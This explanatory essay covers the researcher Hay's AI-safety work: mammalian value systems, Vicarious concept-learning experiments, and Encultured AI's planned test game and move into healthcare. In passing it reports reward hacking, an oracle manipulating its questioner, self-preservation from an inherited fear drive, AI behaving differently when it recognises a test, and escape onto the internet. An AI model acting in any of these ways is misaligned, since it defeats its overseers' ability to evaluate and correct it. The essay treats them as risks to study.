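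LeDoux's objection does little to weaken the proposal, because a machine that learns from behaviour needs information about what drives the behaviour, whether or not anyone feels it. Barrett's objection is a bigger problem for the proposal. If people learn the categories of anger and love from those around them, the mammalian share of what they care about could be small, and a machine that began with Panksepp's list would be in the same position as the robot that expected play. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* disputes the list for a different reason, arguing that there is no small set of basic emotions and that emotions are better classified by the particular reward or punishment involved.

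### Whether inherited drives are good ones

If Panksepp was right about all seven systems, people inherit RAGE as well as CARE, but that is no reason to want more RAGE. Evolved drives also don't reliably promote fitness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats them as stand-ins for fitness that sometimes fail, as when an animal eats a fruit that tastes sweet but is poisonous.

How much this matters depends on whether the machine has the drives itself or only expects to find them in people, and Sarma and Hay are not entirely clear which they mean. Most of the paper is about a first guess at human values, but they also imagine an AI "constructed around a core mammalian goal structure", and describe desirable behaviour as mammalian values merged with AI cognition. A machine with its own FEAR system would presumably try to avoid being switched off, which would break one of the principles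 they take from Russell, that the machine should have no innate desire to protect itself.

It seems much safer for the machine to expect these drives in people than to have them itself. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats the proposal as a way to understand human values without copying human biases, and adds that the right values for an AI may differ from ours. But a machine that recognises RAGE in its owner still has to decide whether to help the owner get revenge or wait for the anger to pass, and Panksepp's list doesn't provide a rule for choosing between them.

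It doesn't settle the case of the robot cook either. A robot that knew about CARE might recognize that people become attached to animals. But whether this family keeps rabbits as pets or for stew depends on culture and circumstance, and Sarma and Hay observe that on a farm one animal may be both. So their opening example depends largely on the part of human values that the machine has to learn later.

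Sarma and Hay also hope that shared drives would make conflicts easier to resolve. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, it may be because one likes spice and the other noodles, and they can both go to a Thai restaurant. They suggest that a more intelligent machine might find similar solutions between whole cultures. This might work where people want different things, but two groups that want the same piece of land may be in conflict because their values are the same.

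### The follow-up papers

*AI Safety and Reproducibility*, written with the psychologist Adam Safron of Northwestern University, responds to the weakness of the underlying science. Large replication projects had failed to reproduce many published results in psychology. Sarma and colleagues proposed first repeating the experiments behind "linchpin" findings about human values, those that would most raise confidence in a whole body of research if they held up. For disagreements about interpretation, which repeating an experiment would not resolve, the paper suggests structured discussion among experts, possibly starting with how far emotions are innate.

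In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), Sarma, Safron and Hay suggest that AI researchers should also study simulated animals, beginning with simple ones such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They propose testing these animals for the faults that worry safety researchers. For example, they compare addiction with reward hacking, in which an AI collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted, and ask whether some species are more prone to it than others.

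Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, took a different approach to safety. An "oracle" AI only answers questions, so it can affect the world only through the person who asks. A superintelligent oracle could still manipulate that person, and Sarma and Hay worried that it might exploit errors in its own components to do so. So they looked for a component that researchers could make reliable straight away, and chose computer algebra, software that solves equations and integrals symbolically.

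Computer algebra systems can make mistakes in special cases. Given an equation like (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0, a program may first simplify the left side to x − 1 and then report the solution x = 1, even though the original expression is 0/0 there and has no value. A program may also give the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which fails when n = −1, because the answer is then a logarithm. Theorem provers avoid such mistakes by checking every step of a proof against fixed axioms, but they are poor at simplifying expressions. Sarma and Hay recommended combining the two. The safest way is to rebuild the algebra inside the prover, but existing algebra systems took programmers hundreds of years of combined work. As an easier alternative, they suggested flagging each proof step that relies on computer algebra and lowering one's confidence in the result accordingly.

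The paper set aside systems that answer questions in ordinary language as poor models of an oracle, partly because their designs varied so much and might not last. The designs of 2017 did not last, but the leading AI systems are now best known for answering questions in ordinary language.

### Vicarious

Hay's papers with Sarma list him at Vicarious, and two of them note that his views were not necessarily the company's. Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix founded Vicarious in 2010 to develop software that could think and learn like the human brain, according to the World Economic Forum's *Dileep George*. Phoenix wanted human-level AI, and told an interviewer in Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence* that it could help solve, in hours or days, problems such as curing cancer. ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious*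 (2022) reported that the company had raised $250 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Samsung. By then it was selling robots as a service to industry.

At Vicarious, Hay worked on control, meaning how a robot should choose its actions. His staff profile has no dates, but he was there by 2017 and still there in November 2018. Intrinsic, a robotics software company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought the Vicarious business in April 2022. Phoenix and the engineers joined Intrinsic, while George took a smaller research team to DeepMind, as Intrinsic announced in *mission momentum*. Intrinsic moved into Google in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google brings robotics software company Intrinsic in-house to accelerate physical AI* (2026).

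### Learning what a container is

Hay was first author of *Behavior Is Everything* (2018), a Vicarious paper on how a machine could learn concepts by acting. Hay, Stark and colleagues argue that containment means a thing inside a container can't move freely out of it, and that an image classifier misses this when it learns to label boxes and cups as containers by their hollow shapes. Their agent learns the concept as a behaviour. To find out whether it is in a container, it moves down until it lands on something, then looks for a wall on each side.

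The tests took place in PixelWorld, a simulated grid of 20 by 37 pixels with simple physics. The agent is a single pixel that can move up, down, left or right. It sees only the three-by-three square around itself, so it has to move around even to discover that there are two objects rather than one. In some tasks it has to recognise whether a concept applies, and in others it has to bring the concept about, for example by getting into a container. In both it finishes by sending a signal, and it is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for being right.

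The agent can reuse what it has learned. Once it has a skill for finding a left-hand corner, a more advanced skill can call on it as if it were a single move and use the signal it sends back. Hay and colleagues compared agents that had such earlier skills with an agent that had to learn each concept from nothing. For recognition they also tested an ordinary image network, which saw the whole grid but could not act. These are the average success rates:

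| Method | Recognising a concept | Bringing it about |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 79.9% | cannot act |
| Agent with no earlier skills | 74.5% | 52.7% |
| Agent with earlier skills chosen by hand for each concept | 84.9% | 74.5% |
| Agent with a shared set of earlier skills | 80.2% | 75.0% |

The largest gains came on tasks that need a long search. When the task was to tell two objects from one, the agent with no earlier skills scored 52.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that guessing would score on recognition tasks, because it never looked beyond the first object. The agent with hand-picked skills climbed over the first object to check for another, and scored 90.4 per cent.

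The comparison with the image network is less clear. The agent with a shared set of skills only matched it on average. The agents did much better at telling containers from similar shapes with holes, and at telling objects that can be pushed from those that cannot, but had less of an advantage where the difference was easy to see. This fits the paper's argument, since pushing an object shows whether it moves. The agents with earlier skills also had more training than the one without, which Hay and colleagues defend on the grounds that the method is meant to make earlier experience useful. More seriously, they reported the best test result from five training runs, so a typical run would do worse.

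The method also needed a lot of human help. People designed the sequence of simpler tasks, and the reward for getting into a container depended on a logical definition of "inside", which the simulator checked against the true position of every pixel. Hay and colleagues hoped to extend the work to robots, but a robot in a kitchen has no such record of where everything is. The stamp collecting device has the same problem counting real stamps.

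## Encultured AI: a video game for testing AI, and the move to healthcare

Hay trained the agents in PixelWorld in a simulation without people. At Encultured AI, he and Andrew Critch planned an online video game in which researchers could watch how an AI system behaved among human players. The company seems never to have released the game, and by 2024 it had turned to healthcare.

Critch is a mathematician with a doctorate from Berkeley. According to *Andrew Critch*, a biography from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, he has been an algorithmic trader at Jane Street and a research fellow at MIRI, and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. He also works at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell leads.

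Critch and Hay founded the company in Oakland, California, in 2021, according to Protocol Labs' job-board profile *Encultured AI*. It is a public benefit corporation, according to LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)*, so it seeks a profit but is also legally committed to a public purpose. Its stated purpose was to develop technology for the long-term survival and flourishing of humanity and other sentient life. Critch is chief executive and Hay's title is cofounder. When a commenter congratulated Critch on starting an organisation alone, he replied that he had founded it with Hay.

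### What safety research was missing

Critch and Hay explained their plans in three joint posts between 8 and 18 August 2022. They began with existential safety, their term for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In Encultured AI's first post, they listed topics that some researchers already studied for this purpose, such as making AI systems truthful, teaching them what people want and working out what goes on inside them. They thought the world would be better if at least a fifth of all AI researchers moved to these topics, but that the field had almost entirely missed some others.

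One was that people have soft bodies. The agent in Hay's 2005 theory has inputs and outputs, but neither it nor anyone it might help has a body. But a robot that lifts an elderly patient out of bed must avoid holding an arm too tightly. Critch and Hay pointed out that researchers in surgery and prosthetics deal with such problems but seldom consider what those problems mean for existential safety.

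Another was health at several scales. People have healthy or unhealthy cells, organs, minds, relationships and communities, and Critch and Hay thought it was more than a coincidence or a metaphor that we use the same word for all of them. They wanted to test whether an AI could help at several scales at once. For instance, a chatbot that cheers up a lonely person every evening might also lead that person to stop seeing friends.

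Critch and Hay had most to say about boundaries. Living things maintain cell membranes, skins, homes and territories, and people also have subjects they won't discuss with strangers. Critch and Hay argued that respecting boundaries is often a more specific version of an aim safety researchers already have, which is to make an AI minimise its side effects. If a cleaning robot reads its owner's diary and puts it back exactly where it was, it has crossed a boundary despite having almost no effect on the house.

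Critch and Hay believed that some principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to apply across species and scales. They cited the biologist Michael Levin, who studies the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange signals. Experimenters can make genetically cancerous cells behave normally, and healthy cells form tumours, by opening and closing these channels without altering any genes. Critch and Hay treated such cancer as misaligned behaviour by cells. They also described six of Panksepp's seven emotional systems, all but SEEKING, as inherited rules of thumb for managing boundaries between individuals. They included videos of people who had learned to get along with lions and with bees, but only as illustrations.

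The cancer research shows that boundaries matter a great deal to cells, but that finding is still far from a rule that an AI could follow. Crossing a boundary is sometimes acceptable, as when a surgeon cuts through skin or a good friend brings up a subject one would rather avoid. Whether it is acceptable usually depends on permission, or on a judgement about what the person would want, so an AI that respected boundaries would still need to understand people's values.

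The last missing topic, which gave the company its name, was culture. Cats everywhere use much the same body language, whereas people speak thousands of languages, which they must learn from others. Critch and Hay argued that people also learn many of their values this way, particularly in childhood, and that an AI might be able to do the same. They wanted to test AI systems in simulations of simple cultures, not just among separate agents. An AI could also change the culture it learns from. If millions of people ask the same assistant how to word an apology, its habits may become the general standard of good manners. In "Mammalian Value Systems", Hay had left culture for the machine to learn later, but he and Critch now made it a research topic in its own right.

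One commenter gave the company a 90 per cent chance of failing, but thought the failure might be useful. They expected advanced AI systems to become deceptive and seek power by default, and doubted that an AI far more capable than people would care about human culture any more than people care about how weaker animals live. This is a fair criticism of the list, because knowing a culture well would help an AI manipulate people as much as serve them, and nothing in the list would make the AI prefer to serve them.

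### Why a game

To test whether an AI can adapt to people's values, the company needed a lot of people. Critch and Hay first thought of paying them, and then decided to offer a service that people would want anyway and wouldn't mind researchers experimenting on. In Encultured AI's second post they compared six possibilities:

| Service | Allows tests of physical help? | Calms relations between countries? | Good source of data? | Can the company grow safely? |
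|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | In simulation | Potentially | Yes | Yes |
| Healthcare | Yes | Yes | Difficult | Yes |
| Agriculture | Yes | Yes | Not very | Perhaps |
| Social media | No | Not much | Yes | Perhaps |
| Therapy | No | Unclear | Difficult | Perhaps |
| Education | No | Not much | Yes | Less easily |

They considered growth safe if the company could follow its customers' money and still end up doing what it was founded to do. Education did badly on this because parents and governments pay for it, while children and students use it. Governments might also see another country's progress in educational AI as a tool for propaganda. A rival's progress in farming would hardly alarm them, but farming software would not bring in many users to learn from. Social media would bring in many users and suited experiments with language models, but it offered no good way to represent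 a soft body. Therapy and coaching had the same drawback and also involved sensitive personal data.

Critch and Hay nearly chose healthcare instead of games. A company making prosthetics, for example, would have let them study what they most wanted to, helping real people with real bodies. They rejected healthcare because privacy rules made medical data hard to obtain. Games didn't have that problem, could simulate bodies, and made money only if players enjoyed them.

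A commenter disputed that last point, arguing that game companies have an incentive to make their games as addictive as they can without driving players away. People do pay for games they wish they could stop playing. This matters for the research as well as the business, because the founders' proposed test of an AI depended on whether players were having fun.

### The test

In Encultured AI's announcement of the game, Critch and Hay described a world where many people would be enjoying themselves in different ways, and a researcher would add an experimental AI. If the AI spoiled the fun, by wrecking things or by subtly changing the players' culture in ways they disliked, that would be a good reason not to let it act on its own in the real world. If the game became successful enough, the company could challenge the leading AI developers to have their systems play it "in a way that humans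 end up endorsing".

The founders hoped that people could learn about living with AI where mistakes would do little harm, though they did not expect the company to save the world by itself. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland connected the plan to Critch's worry about a race in which several developers with equally powerful systems all skip safety checks for fear that another will go first. A shared test that made failures visible might reduce that pressure.

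A commenter on the announcement objected that an AI may behave differently if it realises it is in a game. The commenter argued that any AI as clever as a person would find out, because members of the public would be playing and nobody would be trying to keep the test secret. A few experts under tight control might keep the secret, the commenter wrote, but they would produce too little data for training. The commenter also thought it unwise to let such an AI talk freely to large numbers of gullible strangers. Another commenter largely agreed, and thought the game would be valuable only if the public version used well-vetted models and researchers tested new ones in high-security settings.

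The objection has become more pressing since 2022. By 2025 researchers had found that leading language models can often tell a test from ordinary use.

This objection weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and that a safe one passes the test 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent. A system that passes is then 83 per cent likely to be safe, and one that fails is 94 per cent likely to be unsafe. If half the unsafe systems recognise the test and behave as well as the safe ones, a pass raises the probability of safety only from 50 to 62 per cent, but a system that fails is still 89 per cent likely to be unsafe. The objection therefore leaves mostly intact the founders' original claim that an AI which spoils the game is not ready for the real world. It is a bigger problem for the challenge to AI developers, who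 would want a pass to count in their favour.

Larsen and Lifland's post raised a different problem. Larsen, who wrote most of it, expected the hardest parts of alignment to appear only once an AI was powerful enough to control the world, when it would be too late to learn from them. On that view, people would learn little from failures in a game about the ones that mattered most. But Larsen conceded that the game could be very helpful if AI improved slowly and its failures were obvious in the game and fairly easy to fix. Much of AI's misbehaviour has appeared in systems too weak to take control, which strengthens the case for looking for failures early but doesn't show that later failures will resemble the early ones.

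### The founders' commitments

Critch and Hay also set out principles they hoped other game companies would adopt. The game would remain open to experiments and would reward cooperation more than other games do. If players demanded violence, the company might allow some, but it would also reward players for finding ways to avoid it.

They promised that nothing in the game would be able to suffer consciously. They thought the AI systems of 2022 were unlikely to suffer, but said they would watch for any change and promote industry-wide standards. The promise would have been hard to check because there is no agreed test for consciousness.

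They also promised to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself until it is far beyond human control. They said they would take more care than other companies to keep such a system from forming in the game and escaping onto the internet, though they considered this extremely unlikely with the technology they planned to use.

A reader of Encultured AI's announcement on the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, asked about the board, the investors and what would keep the company to its principles when they conflicted with profit. No reply from the founders appears in the discussion.

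### Whether they could make a game

Some readers liked the research idea but doubted that the founders could make a game. One commenter had looked at the company's website and found plenty about AI, but nothing about what players would do and no vacancy for a game designer. The commenter was about 80 per cent confident that the founders would be shocked by the difficulty and give up within a year. This prediction was based on the commenter's own experience in several enthusiastic teams of beginners, all of which failed within a month or two. The commenter advised the founders to build AI for existing studios in exchange for the chance to run experiments.

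Other readers replied that the team included Brandon Reinhart, a professional developer since 1998 who had worked on *Unreal Tournament* at Epic Games and then spent 12 years at Valve, on games including *Team Fortress 2* and *Dota 2*. The critic had missed this, but still couldn't tell what the game was about. Another commenter, who designed partly cooperative games, warned that even an experienced developer could badly underestimate how much work it takes to invent a new kind of game.

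On the EA Forum, a reader asked why the company didn't put its AI into a popular game that was easy to modify, such as *Minecraft*. That would have provided players immediately and avoided the risk of the research failing because the game was dull. One possible reason, suggested by the list of missing topics, is that *Minecraft* is made of blocks and Critch and Hay wanted soft bodies. They had therefore decided to begin with a physics engine, software that calculates how things in a simulated world move and collide. It was meant to let people and artificial agents interact in much more detail than usual. But the tests of culture and cooperation hardly needed soft bodies, and the company could have started those in somebody else's game.

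### The turn to healthcare

The physics engine is the only part of the game that the founders publicly said they had started. In 2024 a reader noticed that the company had moved to healthcare. The reader asked Critch for a post-mortem, and asked whether another team should take over the designs and prototypes. The founders do not appear to have published a post-mortem.

The company's blog presented the change as a natural step. It said the company had always hoped its research on how people and AI interact would be useful beyond entertainment, and had come to see healthcare as the likely next stage after gaming. The comparison of services partly supports this, since healthcare was nearly chosen in 2022, but it doesn't explain why the company moved on before the game came out. The commenter who expected the founders to give up was right, but there is no public evidence on whether they did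 so in less than a year or because game design was difficult.

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gave a much gloomier reason for choosing healthcare. He put the probability that AI will lead to human extinction at 85 per cent. He attributed 35 percentage points of this to people losing control of one of the first AI systems to reach general human ability, and the other 50 to a slower process he called industrial dehumanisation, which could happen even if AI systems followed instructions.

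In this scenario, companies gradually automate mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and the other industries that machines need, until these industries can run without people as workers or customers. Pollution, resource depletion or war then kills everyone. Critch expected 1 to 10 per cent of people to tolerate this, some because they see AI as humanity's rightful successor, and he expected that group to grow more powerful as the process went on. He therefore wanted to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, including healthcare, farming and education. Companies in these industries make money only while there are people to serve, so they have a reason to lobby for keeping people alive.

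One reader asked how people could keep this influence over the economy without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that people would have to keep some power, almost by definition, and that they still had some in healthcare, for example, as the final customers. But patients have this power only as long as they, their insurers or their governments can pay, and that money would also be at risk in an economy that no longer needed human workers. It is also unclear how much one small start-up could change, although Critch wanted many others to found similar businesses and said he would find helping patients worthwhile in any case.

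Critch wrote all this in the first person and did not attribute his probabilities or his economic argument to Hay or to Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-developer whom he also called a cofounder. He did say that both men had thought deeply about AI's effects on humanity for well over a decade.

Critch's view of games had changed as well. In 2022 he and Hay wrote that games could be good for relations between countries. In 2024 he listed entertainment and education as industries where one country's progress might alarm another, because both can spread propaganda.

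### Artificial general healthcare

The company's blog described its goal for 2027 and beyond as "artificial general healthcare", meaning technology that could repair damage to many kinds of complex system, from cells and organs to whole people and perhaps groups of people. It suggested that the mathematics needed to treat an autoimmune disorder, in which the body attacks itself, might be similar to the mathematics of a social or political breakdown. The company hoped to be a healthy part of systems that large, and did not expect to control them.

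This turns the 2022 idea of health at several scales from a research topic into a long-term plan. The plan has a weakness at the largest scale. Doctors broadly agree on what a healthy joint is, and a patient with arthritis usually wants one, but people agree less about what a healthy society is. For example, an employer may see a strike as harmful while the workers see it as a way to fix a problem. Anyone trying to heal that conflict would first have to decide which side was right.

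The actual service was much more modest. Critch explained to a reader that a patient could hire the company to gather their medical records, research a health question and prepare good questions for a doctor's appointment. The company would use its own AI tools without training them on sensitive patient data, and the patient could have the records deleted afterwards. This largely avoids the privacy problem that ruled out healthcare in 2022, since patients hand over their own records. But it also gives up much of the original reason for offering a service, which was to collect data from many people for testing AI.

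Encultured AI tried out several names for its healthcare business in advertisements, including BayesMed, CureWith and HealWith, according to HealthcareAgents' *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare*. The form lists Encultured as the parent company and offers help to patients and clinicians, mostly in the United States. According to MATS, Encultured AI now does business as HealthcareAgents. In its job application form, the company calls itself a small start-up with a lot still to build.

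Critch's website also lists theMultiplicity.ai with the other two names as a single full-time job. AiDOOS's software directory entry, *theMultiplicity.ai*, describes it as a service that sends one question to several leading AI models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, and shows where their answers agree and differ. That could be useful for medical research because one model's confident mistake might stand out against the others' answers, though models trained on similar material may make the same mistake.

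In 2024, Critch still described Hay as a cofounder of the healthcare business. No public source shows whether Hay works there in 2026 or what part he played in the later products.
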